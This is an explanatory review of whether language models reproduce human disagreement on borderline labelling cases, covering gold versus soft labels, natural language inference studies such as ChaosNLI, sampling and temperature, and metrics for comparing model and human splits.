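# Whether language models reproduce human disagreement on borderline cases

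## Divided judgments, gold labels and how a model answers

Developers use human judgments to train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People largely agree on many questions but split on others, often because the case is ambiguous or their values differ. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term human label variation for this kind of disagreement, to distinguish it from mistakes such as a slip of attention. Researchers have since begun to ask whether language models reproduce this variation.

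Suppose a manager writes to an experienced colleague, "Well done, you managed the whole report by yourself!" The company asks 100 people whether the message is "demeaning", and 60 answer yes and 40 answer no. The human split, meaning the share of people who give each answer to one case, is 60% yes and 40% no. Because the minority is that large, the message is a divided case.

The company wants one answer per message, so it takes a majority vote and records "demeaning: yes" for this message. It would record the same label if all 100 people had found the message demeaning, or if only 51 had. The 40 dissenting answers are lost, so nobody can find out who gave them or why.

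### From annotators to a gold label

Annotators read guidelines, then label one item at a time by choosing an answer from a fixed list, such as toxic or not toxic, noun or verb, or response A or response B. Few projects can pay for 100 answers per item, and a handful is more common. The developers then reduce those answers to a gold label, the single answer they record as correct.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes several ways that dataset projects turn divided judgments into a single gold label. Under majority voting, the project uses the most frequent answer, and if there is no majority, it either drops the item or pays another annotator to break the tie. Some projects set a stricter threshold, up to a unanimous vote. In others, an expert decides the label for each item. A statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates how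 often each annotator confuses one label with another, and weights the answers accordingly.

A majority vote labels the manager's message demeaning. Requiring unanimity removes it from the dataset, along with most of the other contested material. Using an expert replaces the crowd's view with one person's. The Dawid-Skene method can give less weight to an annotator who regularly sides with the 40, because a consistent minority view is statistically similar to habitual error.

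*Perspectives in Play* (2025) calls majority voting the most common technique in traditional machine learning for combining annotators' answers, and notes that for yes/no questions developers store the result as a "hard label", a 1 or a 0. With a small panel, the result also depends on chance. Suppose 60% of a large population would call the message demeaning and 40% would not, and a project draws five annotators from it at random. At least three of the five will answer yes about 68% of the time. In the other 32% of draws, the gold label will be "not demeaning", against the majority of the population. About 9% of panels will be unanimous one way or the other, so even their raw answers would show no disagreement.

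Gold labels are still appropriate for some questions. Plank accepts a single correct answer where people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but objects to one for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. A vote count cannot show why an annotator's answer to such a question departs from the gold label. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) points out that the answer may be noise, or it may come from the annotator's different experience, beliefs or opinions.

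An alternative is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who gave each answer, so the manager's message gets 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, presents these label distributions as a way to preserve uncertainty and differences in values that a hard label removes. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a model trained only on majority labels will not learn that certain groups of people consider certain items harmful.

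### A model's answers as a distribution

A person who judges the message gives one answer, but a language model can give many because its output involves a random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how this works for readers outside the field. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A procedure called the decoder then selects a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The decoder can take the most probable token each time, but more often it draws one at random according to these probabilities.

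Suppose a user asks a model whether the manager's message is demeaning and allows only "yes" or "no". If the model assigns probability 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no", asking 100 times will yield roughly 60 yeses. The frequencies of these sampled answers estimate the model's distribution, but a short series estimates it poorly. With ten repetitions, the same model produces exactly six yeses only about a quarter of the time, and any count from four to eight is unsurprising.

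Many current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. Each token of that reasoning is sampled at random, so two runs can reason differently and reach different answers. The overall probability of "yes" can no longer be read from a single step, so the practical way to estimate it is to sample repeatedly.

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable candidates. The decoder divides all scores by the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged, as Krishnamurthy (2026) notes in a mathematical review, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most probable candidate, and higher ones spread it more evenly. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-support system has four candidate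 actions, and the leading one has a probability of 64% at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2.

To calculate the effect of temperature on a one-word answer, we raise each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 0.5, this means squaring each probability. The squares of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. The table applies this rule to three models that give different probabilities to their most likely answer at temperature 1.

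| Temperature | Model with 60% yes | Model with 90% yes | Model with 99% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 55% | 75% | 91% |

At temperatures close to zero, all three models answer yes almost every time. A hundred identical answers at that setting are therefore weak evidence of collapse, in which a model gives one answer nearly every time on a case that divides people. The model may assign probabilities of 60% and 40% to the two answers and still give only the more likely one. A high temperature does not restore a split that the model lacks. It lowers the probability of the third model's preferred answer from 99% to 91% on every question where the model is that sure, including those on which no human would dissent.

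Researchers do not always use temperature 1. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, drew ten answers per item at 0.7 for conventional models and 0.6 for reasoning models, following official recommendations. For a one-word answer, a temperature of 0.7 would turn 60% into 64%. This distortion is small, but it always favours the majority side of the model's own distribution. Some newer models accept only a temperature of 1, which is convenient for measuring that distribution. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. According to an error message quoted by a user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a small GPT-5 model accepts only the default of 1.

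Repeated runs can also differ for reasons other than random sampling. Hydari and Iqbal list the grouping of requests on a server, small numerical differences in the computation and unannounced changes of model version. These may cause some of the variation in a set of sampled answers.

A second way to get a distribution from a model is to ask for one, with a question such as "What percentage of people would call this message demeaning?" Papers often call the reply a verbalized distribution. It may differ from the distribution of sampled answers. Asked whether the message is demeaning, a model could answer "yes" in all 100 runs and still correctly estimate that 40% of people would answer "no".

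### The stages of training

A model's probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which is trained to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. Anthropic, which develops Claude, notes in its glossary that such models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions.

Instruction tuning is the further training that turns the predictor into an assistant. Typically it uses examples of requests paired with suitable responses.

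Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also relies on annotators. They rank several answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. The assistant is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Annotators can disagree about these rankings just as they did about the manager's message.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code. Krishnamurthy points out that RLVR cannot be used for subjective tasks because no such checker exists for them. For example, no program can verify that a message is demeaning. Users will still ask such questions of a model trained with RLVR on mathematics, and the model will answer with habits it learned from problems that have one right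 answer.

### From recorded answers to new cases

On divided cases, a model's answers may or may not be distributed like people's. If 60 of 100 people call the manager's message demeaning, a model sampled 100 times might answer yes about 60 times, or 100 times, or 15. Researchers can measure the difference between the two distributions if the individual human answers were kept.

A harder question is how a successor would apply "demeaning" to cases that no one has judged yet, if people disputed the term but the successor inherited a record of only one side. A successor here is a later AI system that earlier systems have partly built or trained and that is meant to keep their values. "Demeaning" is a value term, a word that evaluates as well as describes, like "cruel", "fair" or "harmful". This kind of inheritance is already beginning. Ni and colleagues note that language models are widely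 replacing human decisions in text classification, in judging which chatbot answer is preferable and in grading other models' output, while evaluations typically check only whether a model predicts the majority label. Labels that one model produces this way can become training material for the next.

To continue the invented example, imagine the successor runs a translation service that automatically simplifies its text for readers it takes to be non-native speakers. Is that demeaning? The record contains the manager's message but nothing about translation services. Suppose the 60 people who answered yes hold that treating a competent adult as less able is demeaning whatever the intention, and the 40 who answered no think the word requires a wish to belittle. Each position is a reading of the term, meaning a consistent way of applying it across cases. The simplified translations are demeaning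 on the first reading but not on the second, since nobody wished to belittle anyone.

The gold label "demeaning: yes" gives a successor a precedent for the first reading and against the second. The soft label of 0.6 would be better because it at least shows that people disagreed, but it would not show whether they disagreed about intention, the difference in rank between manager and colleague, or how to hear the words "by yourself".

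This is why a good match between model and human splits does not settle the successor's problem. If 100 people split 60 to 40 on each of two messages, and the same 60 answer yes both times, then everyone treats the two messages alike. A model that draws each answer independently, with a 60% chance of yes, matches the human split on each message exactly. But it will answer yes to both messages only 36% of the time and no to both 16% of the time. In the remaining 48% it will call one message demeaning and the other not, which no person did and which fits neither of the readings that produced the split.

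To extend the term as people would, a successor needs some record of which answers belong together across cases, and preferably of the reasons behind them. When a case is new, it also has no human split to check its answer against. Even if it could reconstruct both readings perfectly, it would still have to decide how to handle the simplified translations, which 60 people in its record would object to and 40 would not.

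## When disagreement between annotators is more than error

In Plank's account of human label variation, annotators usually give their best judgment, but their labels still differ because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, people really disagree, or several answers are correct. Researchers can't tell a considered "no" from a careless one by the label alone, so they need to know why the annotator gave it.

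Carelessness is the simplest cause of disagreement. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an annotator who read that Jesuits in Asia had made little effort to convert local people, then accepted the statement that the Jesuits' presence had helped to convert them. The annotator's written reason, about a speaker who "does not understand", has nothing to do with Jesuits and probably belonged to another item.

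Unclear instructions can divide even careful annotators. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) describes a case in which annotators were told that some wax models are on display in a museum and asked whether thousands of people come to see them. One annotator replied that the text gives no visitor numbers, while another thought thousands of visitors likely because museums generally attract crowds. The question did not specify how much general knowledge annotators should use.

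*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates ambiguous wording with the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which either the bird or the cage could be what talks. In a second example, annotators must decide whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive without the context that would show whether it is sincere or sarcastic. In a third, two people understand "You're being ridiculous" in the same way but disagree about whether it is offensive because their values differ.

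Carelessness produces errors, while ambiguity, missing context and conflicting values produce human label variation. Disagreement caused by unclear instructions is harder to classify, because each annotator gives a sensible answer to a slightly different question, yet the project can fix the problem by rewriting its guidelines. More context might also settle whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive, but it would not settle a dispute between people who agree on what happened and judge it by different values.

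### Natural language inference

Researchers have most often studied this variation using natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Suppose the premise is "A woman is on a beach with her feet in the water." The hypothesis "The woman is outside" follows from it, so the annotator labels the pair "entailment". "The woman is in her living room" is a "contradiction". "The woman has brown hair" is "neutral", because the premise neither supports it nor rules it out.

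Under a widely used informal definition, a hypothesis follows from a premise if a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This definition assumes that readers mostly draw the same inferences, so persistent disagreement between them undermines the gold label itself.

Most items have little moral content, so politics or upbringing is unlikely to explain why annotators disagree about them. For the same reason, these studies are only indirect evidence about value terms such as "demeaning".

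### What happens when more people answer

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked whether disagreement on this task is noise or recurs with new annotators. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was to be true. Removing unreliable annotators and unusable answers left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

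If each pair has one true answer and people merely miss it by varying amounts, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve, which would be wider for harder pairs. If people hold two different views of a pair, its ratings should form two clusters. For each pair, the researchers set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. They then compared how well each model predicted the ten ratings they had set aside.

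A single bell curve was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs, but in about 20% of them the more flexible model put more than a fifth of the weight on a second cluster. In one of these pairs, annotators disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Where the models differed, the extra clusters usually improved predictions of unseen ratings, which would not happen if a few stray answers had produced them. The 20% figure is less certain, because ratings that pile up at one end of a slider form a lopsided hump, which two bell curves can fit better than one even if nobody holds a second view.

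Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether missing context caused the disagreement. They collected ratings for 300 word pairs, presented as single words, within sentences and with a full paragraph as the premise. Disagreement rose with more text, from an average variance of 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The extra effort of reading longer texts could scatter the ratings, but random scatter should not create separate clusters, and the evidence for clusters was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words. In one example, people broadly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group leaned towards contradiction while a smaller group stayed near neutral.

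In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) raised the number of annotators to 100 per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 4,645 items. They took 3,113 of these from two standard collections, SNLI and MNLI, picking items on which only three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. The other 1,532 come from αNLI, a related task in which annotators choose the likelier of two explanations for how a story got from its beginning to its end.

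The researchers wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not use agreement to check the quality of the work. Instead, they tested annotators on easy items that had already drawn over 95% agreement. New annotators had to answer five of these correctly before they could start. About one in ten of the later items was also easy, and anyone whose accuracy on the easy items fell below 75% had to stop. These checks remove inattentive annotators, but an attentive person can still misread a hard item.

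A larger panel can distinguish items that look equally contested with only five annotators. Two ChaosNLI items had each received three votes for entailment and two for neutral before 100 new annotators labeled them. In the first, a person is gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split evenly, with 50 choosing entailment and 50 choosing neutral. In the second, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The new annotators chose neutral by 93 to 7, although the gold label was entailment.

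The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items. Nie and colleagues had selected only contested items, so these changes affect about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. The αNLI results better show how common splits are, at least on that task, because the researchers used its entire development set. Its items tended to be either close to unanimous or strongly divided.

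Agreement within a small panel can be misleading too. Jiang and colleagues included 12 MNLI items as attention checks because all five original annotators had agreed on them. When at least ten new annotators labeled each item, the original label was still the most popular every time, but on many items some annotators disagreed for sensible reasons. One of these was the item about wax models, where neutral received 73% of the weight in the new labels and entailment 23%.

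### Separating errors from variation

A split among 100 people can still contain mistakes, particularly if an item is likely to mislead many of them in the same way. To find such mistakes, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four people label 500 items from ChaosNLI and write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each person read everyone's reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own reason for it.

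The 500 items had received 878 different labels, or about 1.8 per item. By this test 129 of the labels were errors, which left 1.5 per item, so much of the variation remained after the review. Rarity was a poor sign of error. When the researchers ranked the labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen them, only 35 of the 100 rarest were errors. Discarding rare labels would therefore have removed many that the annotators who gave them still defended.

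This test lets annotators decide whether their own labels were errors, which can produce odd results. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later rejected that reasoning, so the label counts as an error even though two of the other three annotators accepted the reasoning. Conversely, an annotator who misunderstands a sentence the same way twice will confirm the mistake. Annotators also saw their colleagues' reasons beside their own, so some may have been persuaded to change their minds when their original label was not a slip.

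Written explanations can also reveal differences between people who gave the same label. Jiang and colleagues collected explanations for 122 items in a dataset called LiveNLI, and in 16 of them people chose the same label for different reasons. In one item, the speaker is sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction, one because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. If the hypothesis were about autumn, only the first argument would still apply, so these two annotators might well disagree.

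A gold label or a soft label would treat their answers as identical. Explanations are imperfect evidence, though, since people may construct a reason after choosing an answer. The classification also depended on judgment, as a single researcher sorted the explanations for each item.

### Replacing the text with a photograph

The premises in SNLI are photo captions, so researchers can replace a caption with its photo and ask the same question again. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth et al., 2026) did this for 225 items labelled neutral in SNLI. The same five annotators judged both versions of an item, always starting with the caption.

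Disagreement was higher with the photograph than with the caption on 85 items and lower on 63, even though a photograph contains details that the caption leaves out. On another 22 items, the amount of disagreement stayed the same but the mix of labels changed, and on 27 the annotators moved unanimously from one label to another. Only 28 items kept the same distribution. On average, almost half of the answers to an item would have to change for its caption result to match its photograph result. Some annotators kept their label but gave a different reason for it.

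A human split therefore describes how people respond to one form of a question, and it may change if the form does. The size of the effect is uncertain because, with only five people, one person changing their mind moves a share by 20 percentage points. Nobody judged the same caption twice, so part of the movement may also be ordinary inconsistency.

Riedler and colleagues also tested 13 models that accept both images and text. The best score against the human majority was 91% with captions and 62% with photographs, and every model's probabilities were further from the human distribution with photographs than with captions.

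### Stable groups or unsure individuals

Suppose again that 60 of 100 people call the manager's message demeaning and 40 do not. There may be two groups with stable views, or each person may be unsure and answer yes about 60% of the time. One round of labelling would produce about the same split either way. ChaosNLI's instructions made these cases harder to tell apart by telling uncertain annotators to choose the best category, so a hesitant answer counts as much as a firm one.

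Chew and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary annotators who judge the same sentences twice. For "You're being ridiculous", one answers "offensive" both times and the other "not offensive" both times. For "Oh, that's just perfect", they disagree the first time and then both switch answers. Both sentences get one vote each way in each round, so we can tell the two cases apart only by comparing each annotator's two answers.

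The table shows the results we would expect if 100 people judged the manager's message twice and those who were unsure made a fresh decision each time.

| Population | Yes in one round | Yes both times | No both times | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 firmly yes, 40 firmly no | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| All unsure, each with a 60% chance of yes | 60 | 36 | 16 | 48 |
| 40 firmly yes, 20 firmly no, 40 with an even chance | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

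Existing studies hint that firm views are common. Annotators for LiveNLI could select several labels if they felt uncertain, yet 83% of responses contained only one. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, people rated their confidence from 1 to 6, averaging about 5.4 on unanimous items and about 4.7 on items that divided them 3–2. But a confident person can still give a different answer when asked again a month later.

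The delayed review in VariErr NLI comes closer to a repeat judgment. Chew and colleagues reanalysed it and found that whether people rejected their own earlier labels depended far more on the annotator than on the item. Certain pairs of annotators also consistently accepted or rejected each other's reasoning. The researchers treat this as evidence, but not proof, of differing interpretations, because shared habits, training or expertise could create the same pattern. The review also involved only four annotators, who assessed explanations instead of relabelling the items.

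For a direct test, researchers would ask the same people to judge the same items again after they have had time to forget their answers. They would also need an anonymous identifier for each annotator, to link that person's answers across items. Plank asks projects to release labels in this unaggregated form, with background information where they can do so responsibly. Researchers could then check whether the 40 people who accept the manager's message also accept other messages that are condescending but kindly meant. If they do, they may share a reading of "demeaning". If a different 40 accept the message each time, they may be unsure or hold firm opinions about individual messages, and only repeat judgments would show which.

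## What it means for a model to match a human split

Suppose the company has kept all 100 answers to the manager's message and wants to know whether a language model reproduces the 60/40 split. It needs a comparable figure for the model. Researchers use at least five different figures, and they call several of them the model's "distribution" or "uncertainty". A model can do well on one and badly on another, so a claim that it matches people means little unless the researchers specify which figure they used.

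### Five meanings of a model's distribution

Sampling 100 answers from a model is the closest equivalent to polling 100 people. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, using everyday dilemmas with two possible courses of action. They sampled 20 free-form replies per dilemma at temperature 1 and used another model to classify each reply by the action it recommended. Models often avoid taking sides, so the prompt told them to commit to one action. The results therefore describe the advice users get when they insist on a clear answer.

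Sampled answers also depend on what the model is asked. Ni and colleagues asked models for the label that most annotators would choose. A model that predicts majorities perfectly would reply "demeaning" every time, so a narrow set of samples is partly a result of the prompt. To find out whether the model's own judgments vary, researchers have to ask it to judge the message.

Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities can skip repeated sampling and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer. This works if the model begins with one of those words. An instruction-tuned model may begin with "It depends" or a refusal, and then the two probabilities describe replies it seldom gives. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote out, and concluded that the probabilities heavily misrepresent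 the written answers. The probabilities were also more sensitive than the written answers to the format of the prompt.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this method on models that write a chain of thought. They read the first-token probabilities after the reasoning finished, so each figure describes a single run.

A model's stated estimate of how people would split can be much more accurate than its token probabilities. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told a model how likely the coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The first-token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the figure in the prompt. The model came much closer when it stated the probabilities in words or wrote out 30 flips in a row.

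The same gap appeared when they asked models to represent the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women. On a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete mismatch, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers, and 0.550 when measured by its token probabilities. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363. GPT-4 was clearly better than that baseline with the first two methods and much worse with token probabilities.

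In *SIMBENCH*, which combines 20 datasets of human answers, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) also found that stated splits were more accurate than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model they compared. They therefore used stated splits for those models and token probabilities for base models. This tests each type of model with the method that suits it best, but part of any difference between the types may come from the change of method.

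Pooled answers come from several models. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply from each of ten models from different families, to match their ten human annotators. A pool can be split even if each model always gives the same answer. If six models always called the manager's message demeaning and four never did, the pool would reproduce the human split exactly, but a user who stayed with one model would see only one answer.

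Confidence in being right is a prediction about correctness, and it need not say anything about how many people would agree. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. To compute the usual measure, expected calibration error, they sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

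expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If "correct" means "agrees with the majority vote", a model can be well calibrated while missing the minority entirely. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item on which 60% of people choose one label and 40% disagree. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence does not reflect the disagreement.

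Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that a model can match the human split exactly and still appear miscalibrated. They considered an ideal classifier that gives each label a probability equal to its share of human votes. If every message in a test divides people 60/40, this classifier always picks the majority label with 60% confidence. Its accuracy against the majority label is 100%, so its calibration error is 0.4.

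On the ChaosNLI items taken from SNLI, the ideal classifier had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model that Baan and colleagues had trained for the task, had a lower error of 0.14. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its calibration error to 0.03, but its average distance from the human split fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

### Measuring the distance between two splits

Most of these studies use total variation distance. If P(a) is the share of people who give answer a, and Q(a) is the model's share, then:

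total variation distance = ½ × Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The sum runs over all possible answers. For a yes/no question, the distance is the difference between the two yes shares. Taubenfeld and colleagues call this difference the "distributional gap". Ni and colleagues call it "distributional alignment", although a lower figure means a better match. Baan and colleagues favour the measure because it is symmetric, lies between 0 and 1, and equals the largest error the model makes about the probability of any answer or set of answers.

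Chen and colleagues use Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. It compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q) ÷ 2:

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ × Σ P(a) log₂(P(a) ÷ M(a)) + ½ × Σ Q(a) log₂(Q(a) ÷ M(a))

Terms with a share of zero count as zero. With logarithms to base 2, the result lies between 0 and 1. A simpler measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares P with Q directly and becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that even one person chose. Comparing P and Q each with their average avoids this.

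Variance correlation tests whether a model is more divided on the items that divide people more. For a yes share p, the variance is p × (1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split. Over a set of items:

variance correlation = correlation between the human variances and the model's variances

This is the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is computed across many items. On a single item, we can only compare the two variances.

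The SimBench score puts total variation distance on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than U, a uniform guess that gives every option the same probability:

SimBench score = 100 × (1 − distance(P, Q) ÷ distance(P, U))

If people divide evenly between the options, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. Hu and colleagues therefore replace the denominator with the average distance between the human split and the uniform guess across the dataset. The table applies the measures to the manager's message, which 60% of people call demeaning. Its final column uses an assumed dataset average of 0.335, which is the average across SimBench's general-population questions.

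| Model's answers | Total variation distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Variance (human: 0.24) | SimBench score, original formula | SimBench score, dataset average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% yes | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% yes | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0 | 70 |
| 40% yes | 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.24 | −100 | 40 |
| Always yes | 0.4 | 0.236 | 0 | −300 | −19 |
| Always no | 0.6 | 0.396 | 0 | −500 | −79 |

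The model that answers yes 40% of the time has exactly the human variance, but its majority answer is the human minority answer. By total variation distance, the model that always says yes is four times as far from the human split as the 50/50 model. By Jensen-Shannon divergence it is more than 30 times as far, because that measure gives very little weight to small differences. Values on the two scales are therefore not comparable. The last column shows that a uniform guess can score 70 points on a single divided case, although the scale is defined so that uniform guessing averages 0 over the whole dataset.

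Variance correlation and distance can also rank two models differently. Ni and colleagues give the example of two items with human yes shares of 0.33 and 0.40. Model A predicts 0.40 and 0.33, and model B predicts 0.15 and 0.40. Model A's average error is smaller, at 0.07 against 0.09, but only B correctly predicts more disagreement on the second item. B would be more useful to a company that wants to send its most contested messages to a human reviewer.

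All of these measures can hide errors if researchers average the answers across messages before comparing them. For example, if 60% of people call each of ten messages demeaning, a model that always says yes to six and no to the other four matches people's overall yes share of 60%, but its average distance per message is 0.48.

Averaging over people can also hide a model's errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still gets the overall 50% exactly right, so its distance from the overall split is zero, but its distance from each group's split is 0.6. For value terms, a model could similarly match the population closely while assigning each reading to the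 wrong people.

### What small panels do to the measure

When a panel is small, chance affects the measured distance as well as the gold label. Suppose a population divides evenly on a message and two independent groups of n people judge it. Each group's yes share has a standard deviation of √(0.25 ÷ n), so the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of √(0.5 ÷ n). For a roughly bell-shaped quantity centred on zero, the average size is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. That gives:

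average difference ≈ 0.8 × √(0.5 ÷ n)

The average difference is about 0.25 with five people in each group, about 0.18 with 10, and about 0.06 with 100. Both groups come from the same population, so these differences are due to chance.

Suppose people are evenly split on an item and a model reproduces that split perfectly. If the model is sampled ten times, the share of its answers choosing a given label will differ from the share among ten annotators by 0.18 on average, the same as for a second group of ten people. Sampling the model more often removes only the model's part of the noise. Even a model that stated exactly 50% would miss a panel of ten by about 0.12 on average.

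Taubenfeld and colleagues used 10 annotators and 20 model samples per dilemma. With samples that small, noise would put even a perfect model about 0.15 away from the annotators' split, on average, on an evenly divided dilemma. Many of the models they tested were close to 0.5 away on the most divided dilemmas, which noise cannot explain. But noise could easily explain a difference of 0.03 between two models on a handful of items.

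Noise also makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. SimBench accepts groups as small as 10 for two of its datasets but requires 100 for ChaosNLI and 300 for most of its large surveys. Even a perfect model would lose more points on the small groups, because their measured splits are noisier. The same problem affects the model's side when it has to write out a limited number of answers. Meister and colleagues estimated that even drawing 30 answers from the true distribution would produce an average distance of 0.115 on their questions.

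To find a realistic best score, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 human votes for each ChaosNLI item and compared them with all 100, as if the 20 were a model's prediction. RoBERTa made far larger errors on individual items than these human samples did, with or without the temperature adjustment. The comparison slightly favors the human samples because the 20 votes are among the 100. Votes from 20 new people would have matched the full set a little less closely.

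### Why a constant answer can score well

Researchers who study disagreement often test models only on divided cases. Ni and colleagues built sets of these cases from five sources of labels, covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. They kept an item only if at least two annotators disagreed with the majority and the minority's share was between one third and one half.

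A program that ignores the text and always predicts 50% would have an error of at most 0.167 on any item in such a set, the difference between one half and one third. It would be off by 0.1 on a 3–2 vote and exactly right on an even vote. The language models that Ni and colleagues tested did worse. Their error, averaged over models of different sizes, was above 0.19 for every set and way of prompting. These results can still show which kinds of model come closer to people, but they do not show that any of the models recognised a divided case, because a model could improve its score by predicting close to 50% on every item.

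Always predicting 50% does poorly once the test includes cases on which people agree, because it is 0.5 away from every unanimous vote. Suppose half the messages in a test are unanimous and the other half divide people 60/40. Always predicting 50% gives an average distance of 0.3, while always predicting the majority's answer with certainty gives 0.2. On the divided half alone, predicting 50% is closer, with a distance of 0.1 compared with 0.4. Which strategy looks more human can therefore depend on the mix of cases.

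Researchers can guard against this by reporting the score of a constant answer next to the models' scores and by including cases on which people agree. Variance correlation also helps, because a program that always predicts the same share has no variation to correlate. Ni and colleagues use this correlation only on a separate random sample of 1,000 items per dataset, because human variance in the divided sets has too narrow a range for the correlation to be meaningful.

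The best baseline depends on how common each label is. If annotators call only one post in ten hateful on average, a program that always predicts 10% will usually beat one that always predicts 50%. Hu and colleagues chose the uniform guess of 50% because it requires no knowledge of the human answers, which gives a score of zero a clear meaning. But a model can then score above zero just by learning that hateful posts are rare, even if it can't tell one post from another.

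Using a small panel to choose divided cases also distorts the results. If 80% of a population would call a message demeaning, a panel of five will still split 3–2 either way about a quarter of the time, and the message will enter the test as a divided case. A model that correctly answers yes 80% of the time will then seem to be off by at least 0.2, while a constant prediction of 50% will seem to be off by only 0.1.

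### Two kinds of collapse

A model that collapses on the manager's message may settle on yes, the majority's answer, or on no. If it settles on yes, its answers carry the same information as the gold label, and a successor trained on them would learn the precedent that most people supported. If it settles on no, the successor would learn the opposite precedent.

Total variation distance distinguishes the two on this message, at 0.4 and 0.6, but the difference shrinks as the human split approaches even. At 51% yes, the distances are 0.49 and 0.51. Variance does not distinguish them at all, since it is zero for both. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measure direction separately. Their "directional alignment" is 1 for a case if people and the model lean the same way, and 0 otherwise:

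directional alignment = 1 if (human yes share − 0.5) × (model's yes share − 0.5) > 0

On the manager's message, a model that always answers yes scores 1 because 0.1 × 0.5 is positive, while one that always answers no scores 0 because 0.1 × (−0.5) is negative. A model that answers yes 40% of the time also scores 0, although it has not collapsed. Direction alone is therefore no better than distance as a test of collapse, and researchers need both.

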